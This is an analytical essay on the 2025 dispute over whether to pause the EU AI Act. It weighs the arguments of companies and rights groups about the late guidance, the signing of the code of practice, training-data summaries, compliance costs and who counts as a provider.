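The groups also questioned the companies' sincerity and cited public opinion. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, signed the letter of 3 July three months after saying publicly that regulation was not Europe's problem. Surveys indicated that large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to proceed as planned. Mensch's change of position is awkward for him, but he could have thought regulation a minor problem and still wanted more time. The surveys are evidence that keeping the date was popular, but the public could not know whether companies could meet it.

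### Who was to blame for the late guidance?

The companies' main reason for a pause was that the standards and the code were late. On the standards, the signatories of the 9 July letter replied that "industry actors are currently those mainly responsible for delaying this process". Employees of the companies affected sit on the committees that write the standards, so those companies would benefit from slow work if it led to a postponement. The signatories concluded that the EU should not accept the lack of standards as a reason for delay.

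Their evidence did not fully support the charge. They cited reports on how far industry shapes the standards and the code by Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog that also signed the letter. Influence over what a text contains does not show that companies made it late. In October, Liberties' *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025) repeated the charge almost word for word. But Liberties, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, had signed the July letter, so its reply adds no evidence for the charge.

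The case is stronger for the code. Caroli and Uuk attributed its delay partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. They reported that the drafters and the AI Office had spent two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns, including in workshops that only model providers could attend. This explanation of the delay is plausible. But the Commission had invited companies to raise objections to the drafts, and TotalEnergies, which signed the letter of 3 July, is hardly responsible for what Meta said about the code in February.

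The argument about incentives does not depend on who caused the delay, and even Standerski, Poland's advocate of conditional dates, had accepted it. It counts mainly against an open-ended pause. It is weaker against the two-year pause in the companies' letter, after which the rules would have applied whether or not the standards existed, unless the companies expected to win another postponement.

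### Would a change of date stay a change of date?

The signatories of the 9 July letter feared that an amendment to the Act would change more than its dates. They wrote that recent proposals of this kind had gone "far beyond the initial objectives", and that even targeted changes could therefore weaken fundamental rights. Their example was the Commission's first "omnibus" package, a bundle of amendments to EU laws on corporate sustainability, which they thought had greatly diluted those laws. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened an inquiry into how the Commission prepared the package.

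A supporter of a pause could reply that the same example suggests the EU can change a date without changing anything else. The EU postponed some of the sustainability rules with a short law, which was Poland's model for delaying the AI Act.

But the companies wanted the two years partly "for further simplification of the new rules", as Kroet quoted them. The defenders did not have to predict that a request for delay would lead to a request for simplification, because the companies had already made both. This seems to be the soundest argument against the two-year pause, though it has less force against a delay of a few months with no other amendment.

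The rights groups thought parts of the Act were too weak and might have welcomed amendments to strengthen them. But they expected any changes to weaken the Act, because the Commission had just withdrawn its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to seek compensation.

### Does a delay create certainty or destroy it?

Both sides claimed to be defending legal certainty. The companies considered a duty uncertain until someone had explained how to meet it. Caroli and Uuk argued that a further delay would itself undermine certainty, deter investment and "penalize early movers" who had prepared in good faith. A company that had hired compliance staff for August 2025 would have spent money that its slower competitors had saved. Companies would then have good reason to wait and see whether the EU kept its next deadline before preparing for it.

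The best evidence for this was how governments behaved. In a letter of 23 September, published by the Austrian digital-rights organisation epicenter.works, thirty-one rights groups complained that almost no member state had met its obligations to pass implementing laws and appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. They said governments were hesitating because the EU might delay or amend the Act, which would waste their work. The governments' slowness then became another reason to pause the Act. In June, Virkkunen had noticed a similar effect on companies.

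Governments miss deadlines for implementing EU laws for many reasons, so the talk of a pause may explain only part of these delays. The groups also wrongly claimed that nobody could enforce the general-purpose duties because national authorities were missing. The Commission enforces those duties, so the argument applies instead to the bans and the high-risk rules.

Debating a delay creates this kind of uncertainty as much as the delay itself does. If the EU had quickly adopted a short postponement and ruled out another, companies would again have had a date to plan for. But the defenders doubted that anyone would believe a second date after the EU had abandoned the first.

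In *Don't abandon our values*, Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's head of staff, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee writing the AI standards, made a related argument about the EU's reputation. They warned that a long suspension would confirm that the EU "is strong in drafting legislation but weak in its implementation". They also called giving in to American pressure a "self-inflicted wound", since it would turn EU law into a bargaining chip in trade talks. This gives the EU a reason to avoid appearing to yield, but it doesn't show whether the dates were right, because a postponement justified on its merits would still be justified if Washington wanted it too.

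### Where the defenders disagreed

| Who | General-purpose duties | High-risk rules | The code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of 25 June, as reported by CAIDP and CADE | Resist pressure to weaken them | No position reported | A proportionate minimum that needed outside testing |
| Nemitz and Oueslati, 30 June | No position on a pause | No position on a pause | Worth adopting even without companies' signatures |
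| EDRi and co-signatories, 9 July | No delay | No delay | Too heavily influenced by industry |
| Caroli and Uuk, 10 July | No delay | No separate argument | Weakened, but ready to use |
| Zenner and Hallensleben | No long suspension | A few more months might be needed | Caught up in legal and political difficulties |
| Liberties, October | No delay | No delay | Too heavily influenced by industry |

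The sharpest disagreement about dates concerned the high-risk rules. Zenner and Hallensleben wrote that giving companies a few more months to prepare for them "might even be imperative", and Hallensleben was well placed to know how much work the standards still needed. Rights groups rejected any delay. They considered the high-risk rules the most important part of the Act because those rules protect people when an AI system helps decide whether they get a job or a loan. Most safety-oriented groups said little about these rules. The Future Society opposed delaying them when it signed the 9 July letter, but it did not sign the September letter.

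The groups also disagreed about the code, in a dispute that began before the campaign for a pause. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), published that March, rights groups protested that the third draft had moved several risks into an appendix of voluntary measures. These included risks to fundamental rights and the production of sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act made the same complaint about fundamental rights and democracy in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), insisting that "this was never the intention" of their agreement.

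Safety-oriented groups had got more of what they wanted. Siméon Campos of SaferAI pointed out in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that companies must always manage four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. He called the code's lists of dangerous capabilities and tendencies "pretty state-of-the-art". The two camps still overlapped. CAIDP, which signed the 25 June letter with Hinton and Russell, had criticised the March draft for making assessments of fundamental rights optional. CADE attributes that criticism to the whole coalition, but CAIDP presents it as its own.

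Critics who were disappointed with the code still did not support a pause. In July a group of members of the European Parliament, including Benifei and Voss, alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. A weaker code is also easier to follow, and Caroli and Uuk listed the concessions to industry among the reasons companies no longer needed more time.

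After the general-purpose duties began on 2 August, the dates still in dispute were mainly those for high-risk systems, and much of the argument for keeping them came from rights groups. In September, the Commission asked for evidence on how to simplify the EU's digital laws. The human-rights organisation WITNESS, in its *Submission to Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* (2025), advised against any simplification that would bring new delays. *AIAL's Comments to the European Commission's Digital Omnibus* (Pandit, 2025), written for the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, objected that the Commission wanted to cut "red tape" without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

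Liberties gave the most detailed reply. It argued that companies would use a delay to put many systems on the market without the oversight the Act requires, including assessments of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. It also opposed postponing the duty to label deepfakes, although it accepted that the Act's transparency rules were unclear until the Commission finished its guidelines. In effect, it wanted companies to start complying before the guidance was finished, which was what companies had complained about in July.

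In October, Liberties still believed, based on press reports from September, that the Commission would refuse to pause the Act. By 17 November, Uuk was telling newsletter readers to expect a proposal to delay key parts of it by a year.

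## Did the guidance come too late for companies to comply?

The guidance for general-purpose models was late by the EU's own timetable. *Article 56* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act required the code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, 92 days before the duties began. It came out on 10 July, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so companies had 23 days with the final text, a quarter of the planned time. The Commission published its guidelines on which companies and models the duties covered on 18 July, and its template for the public summary of training data, in the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), on 24 July.

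| Document | Date | Days before 2 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First draft of the code | 14 November 2024 | 261 |
| Third draft of the code, close of comments | 30 March 2025 | 125 |
| Code due under Article 56 | 2 May 2025 | 92 |
| Final draft shown to model providers | 2 July 2025 | 31 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | 23 |
| Guidelines on scope | 18 July 2025 | 15 |
| Training summary template | 24 July 2025 | 9 |
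| Commission confirms the code as a compliance tool | 1 August 2025 | 1 |

Companies knew much of the code's content before July. The drafters presented a first version in November 2024 (IEU Monitoring, 2024) and invited comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until the end of March. EU representatives presented a final draft to model providers on 2 July, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). Members of the European Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full text while Parliament had not. The developers with the most to do therefore had about a month, and it was mainly smaller companies outside the process that had only the 23 days.

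But a draft is an unreliable basis for compliance work. In a press release quoted by IAPP, Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe said the final version had streamlined the safety measures but worsened the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs. If he was right, a company that had prepared for the March draft had done more than necessary on safety and still had new work to do on copyright.

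### The nine-day template

Companies have a stronger case that the template came too late than that the code did. The code is voluntary, but providers must use the template, which is the only official guidance on what the training summary should contain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template lists what providers must disclose about scraped data, including the names of their crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of all domains scraped. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A developer that had not recorded this information while collecting its data could hardly reconstruct it in the nine days before the deadline.

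The AI Office had begun consulting on the template in July 2024 and received more than 430 responses. Later, 111 stakeholders commented on its plans. Companies could guess roughly what the template would require, but not which fields they would have to fill in.

The nine days mattered only to a company about to release a new model, because models already on the market had until August 2027. Other companies had from 24 July, when the template came out, until their next launch to prepare. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, 14 days after the template. Google had at least 100 days before it launched Gemini 3 in November, longer than the Act had allowed between the code and the duties. Mistral had more than four months before it released its 3-series models in early December.

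None of the three companies published a summary close to the template, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5's training data in a single sentence that mentioned the public internet, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The late template is a fair excuse for OpenAI, which released GPT-5 in August, but a poor one for Google and Mistral, which released their models in November and December.

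### How much time would have been enough?

The *Call for evidence Digital Omnibus* (2025), an industry submission from October 2025, proposes a gap of at least six months between the completion of a later code, on labelling AI-generated content, and the start of the duties that code explains. It bases this proposal on the experience with the general-purpose code. By that standard, the 92 days in the Act's original timetable would also have been too short, so the complaint is partly about that timetable and not only about the Commission's delay.

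Six months is a reasonable request for work that involves engineering. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, the AI Office accepted that signatories might need time to put the code's cybersecurity measures in place. Other parts of the code required less work. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, The Future Society complained that companies had kept "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", including the power to set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. That discretion is a safety weakness, but it also makes the code quicker to implement, since a company can start from its existing policy.

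The finished code still left questions open. In October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the code's commitment on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The report concentrates on a measure that divides the job into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". Companies can fairly cite it as evidence that the code was unclear. It also counts against CCIA Europe's proposal to pause until every missing element was in place, because on a strict reading that pause might still be in force.

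### What softened the deadline

The EU's lawmakers had foreseen that the code might be late. Article 56(9) lets the Commission set common rules itself if the code is unfinished by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office finds it inadequate. It would do so through an implementing act, a measure it adopts under powers that an existing law gives it. The duties would have begun on the same day either way, which undermines the argument that they were never meant to apply without a code. The fallback would still have been little help to a company in July, because if the code had run late, the Commission could have used this power only once the duties had begun, and it did not have to use it at all.

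Signing was optional and had no deadline, although the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The main reason to sign was the AI Office's promise of a cooperative first year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *What a grace period for AI companies means*, reported that the Commission at first denied that there was a grace period but had confirmed it by 22 July. Bertuzzi also reported that internal documents and private meetings had already shown the grace period to be an incentive to sign.

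The Commission's explanations differ on how far the promise went. The *General FAQ* says the AI Office will not "necessarily" treat a signatory that is still implementing the code as having broken its commitments. In a longer question-and-answer page, the Commission omits "necessarily" and adds that the AI Office will not reproach such companies for violating the Act.

Companies that did not sign got no such promise, but nobody could fine them for these breaches before August 2026 either. Fines became possible 388 days after the code was published, about twice the preparation time that the October submission proposed for the later code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described the supervision before that date as "very cooperative".

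A company's lawyers might still object that a duty is binding even without a fine, and that they cannot advise a board to ignore the law for a year because the regulator seems lenient. This is a fair complaint about how the EU handled the deadline. It does not justify a two-year delay, but it would have justified postponing the duties by a few months, at least for the training summary, so that the law matched what the AI Office expected in practice.

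### Who signed, and why others refused

| Company | Date in 2025 | Decision | Stated reason or reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 10 July | Would sign | The rules were "manageable" |
| OpenAI | Mid-July | Would sign | A workable way to meet EU rules and grow in the region |
| Meta | 18 July | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and measures beyond the scope of the Act |
| Microsoft | About 18 July | "Likely" to sign, and did | Wanted to be supportive, and welcomed direct contact with the AI Office |
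| Anthropic | By 22 July | Would sign | None reported |
| Google | 30 July | Would sign, with reservations | Worried about copyright, slower approvals and trade secrets |
| xAI | 31 July | Signed only the safety and security chapter | Called the rest harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an over-reach |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, gave the company's reasons in a statement. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, as quoted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). In the longer text reproduced by Mondaq, Kaplan cited the "Stop the Clock" letter to support his claim that the rules went too far, but he did not say that Meta lacked time to follow them.

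Elon Musk's company xAI also objected to the code's contents, saying the safety portion had merit but calling other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). xAI signed only one chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Google had some of the same worries about copyright but still signed. It wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts, but that the Act and the code still risked slowing AI in Europe.

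So the best-known refusals had little to do with timing. Meta objected to the code's content, and a two-year pause would have given it more time to comply without resolving that objection. The companies' objections may have been sound, but they are reasons to change the code rather than pause the Act.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, raised a minor concern about time. "We need to read the documents," he told Reuters, in an article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Two weeks later Microsoft was among the first 26 signatories, as Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported on 1 August. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that companies could say no,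 although those that did had to expect closer scrutiny.

The European Commission's list had grown to 28 companies plus xAI by April 2026, then shrunk to 21 plus xAI by September. Eight small signatories had disappeared and one had joined, with no explanation on the page. All the large American developers that signed in 2025 were still listed. Meta was still missing, as were the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

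### Mistral's two signatures

Mistral joined the call for a two-year pause on 3 July. A week later, on the day the code came out, Politico reported that the company would sign it and considered the rules "manageable", according to Transformer. Black Forest Labs, the German developer of image models, also signed both the call and the code.

One explanation is that the signatories had complained about a missing code, which then arrived. That matches the order of events, but it doesn't account for the companies' request for a two-year pause whether or not the code was ready. The Commission had also presented the final draft to providers the day before the letter was published, though Mistral may have agreed to the letter before then.

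Signing also gave Mistral the closest thing to a pause that was still available. On 4 July the Commission had ruled out a delay, but signatories would get a year of lenient treatment. Bertuzzi thought this grace period might have helped persuade Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit.

Mistral may also have been thinking of its customers. The letter covered the high-risk rules, which apply to companies that build Mistral's models into hiring software or medical devices. Mistral could find its own duties manageable and still want its customers to have more time, particularly if they might otherwise put off buying. It has not published an explanation that settles the question, but the last two motives seem the most plausible, and it could have had both.

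On either account, Mistral, a European developer much smaller than Google, judged three weeks before the general-purpose rules applied that it could manage them. That weakens the July letter's case for postponing them. But Mistral could expect regulators to be cooperative for a year, so "manageable" may not have meant that it would fully comply on 2 August.

### What a signature proves

A provider that signs the code only promises to adhere to it. Even adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the copy of the code on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The Center for AI Safety therefore overstated the benefit when it expected providers to follow the code because regulators would assume that anyone who complied with it also complied with the Act.

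The training summary is a good test of that promise because outsiders can check whether a company has published one. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched model repositories, legal pages and technical reports in January 2026 and found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. All but Meta and xAI had signed the transparency chapter. The same month, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv they were still working out what the rules required.

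The researchers found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI, and a similar document from Microsoft, which the company had not labelled as a summary under the Act. They scored all five against 242 criteria. The Swiss summary scored highest, at 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. In response to the template's question about data from public sources, for instance, Microsoft had written that it follows all laws on personal information.

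Of the five developers, only Bria and Microsoft had signed the code. A Swiss research project and a volunteer-driven Polish one had filled in a form that some of the world's richest companies had not, so it is hard to believe that the form was too difficult or came too late. The comparison is not quite fair, because open projects have less to hide and Bria trains only on licensed data, which requires little disclosure. A company facing copyright lawsuits takes a bigger risk when it lists the websites it scraped, although more time would not remove that risk.

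Open Future suspected that the large providers were buying time until the AI Office could fine them, each waiting for another to go first. Later events fit this explanation. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that by 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the research group behind the January search had found 39 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral. The quality of the summaries makes it less likely that companies had needed the year to prepare them. Most got a C for transparency, and none listed the specific websites the provider had crawled, although the template asks for them.

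Signatories did no better than others on this duty. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a table of grades by model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a model from Tencent, a Chinese company that has not signed, each have a C+ and a C. The results were similar in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector. Its 18 models from signatories scored 27.6 on average, and the other 21 scored 26.3. Almost all of the difference came from documents such as acceptable-use policies, which commercial providers need anyway. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs.

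Outsiders can see less of what companies do about safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Both have signed the code and appear on the Commission's list, despite this difference in their published commitments. The criteria are not the code's, so a low score is not evidence of a breach.

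### The standards that did not exist

The argument that guidance came too late is much stronger for the high-risk rules than for the general-purpose AI rules. In August 2025 a model developer had a finished code, guidelines and a template, though they had only just been published. A company building hiring software had no harmonised standards to follow, and the Commission was not due to publish guidelines on which systems counted as high-risk until February 2026.

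Such companies would also have had less room for error. Model developers had a year in which nobody could fine them, but these companies could have been fined as soon as the high-risk rules applied, because the Act's general penalties were already in force. A high-risk system must also meet its requirements before it goes on sale. A company that misunderstood "human oversight" might have to redesign its product, whereas a developer with an inadequate training summary can publish a better one. The EU later postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the general-purpose date.

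### Did industry delay the standards?

Rights groups blamed industry for the late standards, but their evidence showed only that companies had influenced the texts. Proving that companies caused the delay would take more specific evidence, such as a record of who missed drafting deadlines or blocked votes.

The order of events also counts against the simplest version of the charge, that companies delayed the standards in the hope of a pause. The standards were already behind schedule when Poland proposed a pause in June 2025, and ministers gave the delay as their main reason for considering it. Companies could have anticipated the proposal, or slowed the work after it, but hope of a pause is unlikely to have started the delay.

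Comparing the standards with the code gives the rights groups more support. Companies lobbied hard over both, and the code's drafters handled more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops, yet they finished only about ten weeks late. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission could have written its own rules if they had failed. Company employees help write the standards, in committees that work by consensus and are slow when members disagree. This suggests that letting companies help write the rules slows the work, even if nobody intends to delay it. However, the standards are also a larger and more technical job, and they might have been late whoever sat on the committees.

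Industry blamed the EU for the missing documents. De Champris said that companies were "left in the dark" and that the overall framework needed more time. The October submission does not assign blame. It proposes that any duty that depends on unfinished standards or guidance should start only after a reasonable period for implementation.

That principle is sensible for the many companies that have no part in drafting the standards. A start-up selling software to hospitals is unlikely to have anyone on a standards committee, and it would be odd to penalise it for the committee's delays. But the principle would also reward companies that do write the standards for working slowly, unless the law set a final date that applied whether or not the standards were ready.

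## Would a pause have helped European companies?

The signatories of the July letter argued that the AI Act was making Europe less competitive. But a pause in the duties on general-purpose models would have directly saved money only for the companies that develop them, and few of those are European. Most signatories used other companies' models, so a pause would have affected them indirectly, and not always to their benefit.

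### Who has to comply?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably taken at least 10^25 operations to train, the level at which the Act's presumption of systemic risk begins. Of the twelve developers, seven were American, three were Chinese, one was Saudi and one, Mistral, was European. The American companies had developed 26 of the models and Mistral two.

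These numbers are rough because many developers do not disclose their training compute. Epoch inferred some of the figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it. Another 22 models might have been above the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to publish its own list of models with systemic risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, but these counts come from outside the Commission.

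The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter similarly assumed that "only about 5-15 providers" would have the extra duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. Smaller European developers could then face duties designed for the largest companies. The Commission can prevent this by raising the threshold, without changing any dates.

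The four basic duties cover more companies. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch knew of at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and 126 more that might exceed it. Black Forest Labs, the other model developer named among the signatories, probably has only these duties, because Epoch found no image model above 10^25 operations.

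### When does a customer become a provider?

Companies that use AI had another reason to worry about the general-purpose rules. Many fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and they feared this would make them providers. About a week after the July letter, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned that companies modifying a model in-house could face "full compliance obligations" and advised them to leave such work to outside suppliers if they could.

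The Act does not specify how much a company must modify someone else's model to become a provider. The European Commission set a threshold in its guidelines of 18 July, fifteen days after the letter. A company normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a European insurer fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on its claims records. Epoch estimates that the original training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is about 1.27 × 10^25. The insurer runs 64 chips for a week, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation. By the Commission's hardware formula, it uses:

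64 × 604,800 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 operations

That is 0.04% of the original compute. The insurer would have to do about 800 times as much training to become a provider. Even with 1,000 chips, it would need a year. Training on that scale costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so no company is likely to reach the threshold by accident.

The test is harder to pass when the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. In that case, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25, which is still more than 200 times what the insurer used. For other models the threshold is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22, which the insurer's 64 chips would reach in about 15 days. A company therefore has some reason for concern if it fine-tunes a small model whose developer has not disclosed the training compute.

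A company that extensively retrains another developer's model would have to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modified model counts as a systemic-risk model too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the safety obligations. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen how such retraining would change the risks.

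The European Commission believes few modifications currently meet the test, and its FAQ calls those that do "exceptional circumstances". Companies that fine-tune a model through the developer's online service may not count as modifiers, because the developer still controls the weights.

A company can also become a provider without training anything. If an American developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution of its model, and a European company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, the Commission would usually treat the European company as the model's provider. This would matter most if American developers withdrew their models from Europe, as some signatories feared.

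Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company that signed the July letter, told Sifted that his company was comfortable with 90% of the Act. One of his complaints was that nobody could define the "substantial modification" that turns a user of an AI system into its provider. The one-third test doesn't resolve this, because it covers models rather than systems. In November 2025 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025).

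### What does compliance cost?

One of the few estimates of compliance costs for general-purpose models comes from The Future Society, which later defended the deadlines. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) used the European Parliament's draft of the Act, which the group considered the strictest version under negotiation. The analysis assumed that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, and two rounds of external evaluation in case the model failed the first.

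| Training compute | Total investment in the model | Estimated compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2.1 × 10^25 | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these "back-of-the-envelope calculations" and used them to argue for stricter rules. Its method lowers the percentages by counting the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. Chips and other hardware account for about €413 million of the investment in GPT-4. If training a comparable model cost €50 million instead, compliance would come to about 2%.

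The estimate also doesn't match the final Act's requirements. About €330,000 of each total is for a quality management system, which the Act does not explicitly require of model providers. But The Future Society did not separately price the copyright policy, the training summary, incident reporting or better security. It also left out the cost of launching a model late, which could matter more to a developer than the salaries of five testers. Google listed slower approvals among its concerns when it signed the code.

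The large developers already test their models, so part of the cost is not new. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matches the published policies and model cards of more than a dozen companies to the safety measures in the code's third draft. It does not assess compliance, but it partly supports the defenders' argument that the code built on existing practice. Neither side appears to have published an estimate of the final code's cost, so The Future Society's figures are only a guide to its likely scale.

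A model trained with a hundred times as much compute costs only about 70% more to make compliant, so compliance takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. This supports one of the companies' arguments, since it puts Mistral at a disadvantage against Google. But a pause would have been a poor remedy because it would have spared Google the same work. The code already says that smaller companies should have simpler ways to comply, including exemptions from some reporting, which helps them without helping their largest competitors.

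Much larger figures appear in the debate, but they concern AI systems rather than general-purpose models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats a 2021 estimate that complying with the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. That estimate predates the European Parliament's addition of rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Commission's own assessment of its original proposal put the extra cost at 6% to 10% of investment in a high-risk system, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). These figures may be a reason to reconsider the high-risk rules, but a company cannot use them to estimate the cost of documenting a general-purpose model.

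### What would the Omnibus save?

When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, it estimated that the changes would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. It called these initial estimates. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, arguing that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare.

Most of the savings have little to do with general-purpose models. The Commission wanted to link the high-risk dates to the availability of standards, extend small companies' privileges to somewhat larger ones, and drop a registration requirement for some systems. None of the measures in its summary removes a model provider's duty to document its model, publish a training summary or manage systemic risk. The savings are therefore almost no evidence of the value of pausing those duties.

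The European Commission also promised much larger gains from the wider package of digital reforms. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), it forecast up to €5 billion in lower administrative costs by 2029, and another €150 billion a year from "business wallets", digital tools that let companies prove their identity and exchange documents with authorities. The €150 billion figure assumes that every company adopts a wallet, according to the Commission's questions and answers.

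*EU digital package promises €155B in savings*, in the trade publication eeNews Europe, added the two figures together and credited "streamlined AI and data rules" in its headline. The sum mixes a yearly figure with a total that runs to 2029, and about 97% of it comes from the wallets. Readers could easily conclude that the AI Act was costing Europe a hundred billion euros a year, but the Commission expected its changes to the Act to save less than half a billion.

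### Why did so many users of AI sign?

Most of the 52 companies that signed the July letter use AI rather than develop general-purpose models. They include a bank, an airline, carmakers and energy companies. This is partly because Europe has few large model developers, so any broad coalition of European companies consists mainly of their customers. These companies also had their own stake in the Act because its high-risk rules cover uses such as credit scoring and hiring.

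The letter is therefore better evidence about the high-risk rules than about the general-purpose duties. Airbus and BNP Paribas know what it would take to assess their own AI systems, but they have less direct knowledge of what it costs OpenAI to write documentation. Pausing the documentation duty would mainly have saved OpenAI money. Some of the saving might have reached customers as lower prices, but a million euros per model, spread over all the companies that use it, would hardly have lowered each company's bill.

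These companies also stood to lose something. The Act requires model providers to give them information without waiting to be asked. According to the Commission's FAQ, this includes:

- the tasks the model is intended for, and the acceptable use policy;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the formats of inputs and outputs;
- instructions and technical requirements for integration;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer selected it.

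The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for the companies that build on them. A small customer has little bargaining power to demand this information from Google or OpenAI, so the legal duty matters most to the start-ups that the founders wanted to protect in their letter of 30 June.

The two-year pause would have delayed the rules for general-purpose models and the rules for high-risk systems equally. Model providers' customers would still have received documentation a year before the first high-risk rules applied, but companies building products in the meantime would have gone without it. The loss would have been smaller for companies using older models, whose providers had until August 2027 to comply anyway, or open-source models exempt from the documentation duty.

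Some users were more afraid of losing the models. Weber told Sifted that European companies would be less efficient and less innovative if American developers carried out threats to leave the EU. That would be a serious loss, far bigger than the cost of compliance. But OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duties began, and most of the large American developers signed at least part of the code. This suggests that the duties have not so far been burdensome enough to drive them out.

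Europeans have had to wait for American models before. Martens (2025), in *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus*, written for the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, attributes delays of nearly a year to disagreements among national data protection authorities over the use of personal data in training. Pausing the AI Act would not have resolved those disagreements. Martens does not defend the Act, and argues that Europe should abandon "excessive precaution" and give developers more room to experiment, but he blames these delays on uncertainty and fragmented authority rather than on the cost of compliance.

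### Did more time mean more certainty?

Both sides claimed to want legal certainty, by which the companies meant clear rules and the defenders meant reliable dates. A pause makes the dates less reliable, and it does not by itself make the rules clearer, because someone still has to write the guidance.

With the one-third test, the EU clarified the rules without delaying them. On 3 July a company could reasonably worry that fine-tuning would make it a provider. By 18 July it had a numerical threshold it could check, and the start date had not moved. Some doubt remained because the guidelines do not bind the courts, but two more years without guidelines would have left companies with more doubt. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), companies and others later consulted on simplifying digital law often asked for clearer explanations more than for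 different rules.

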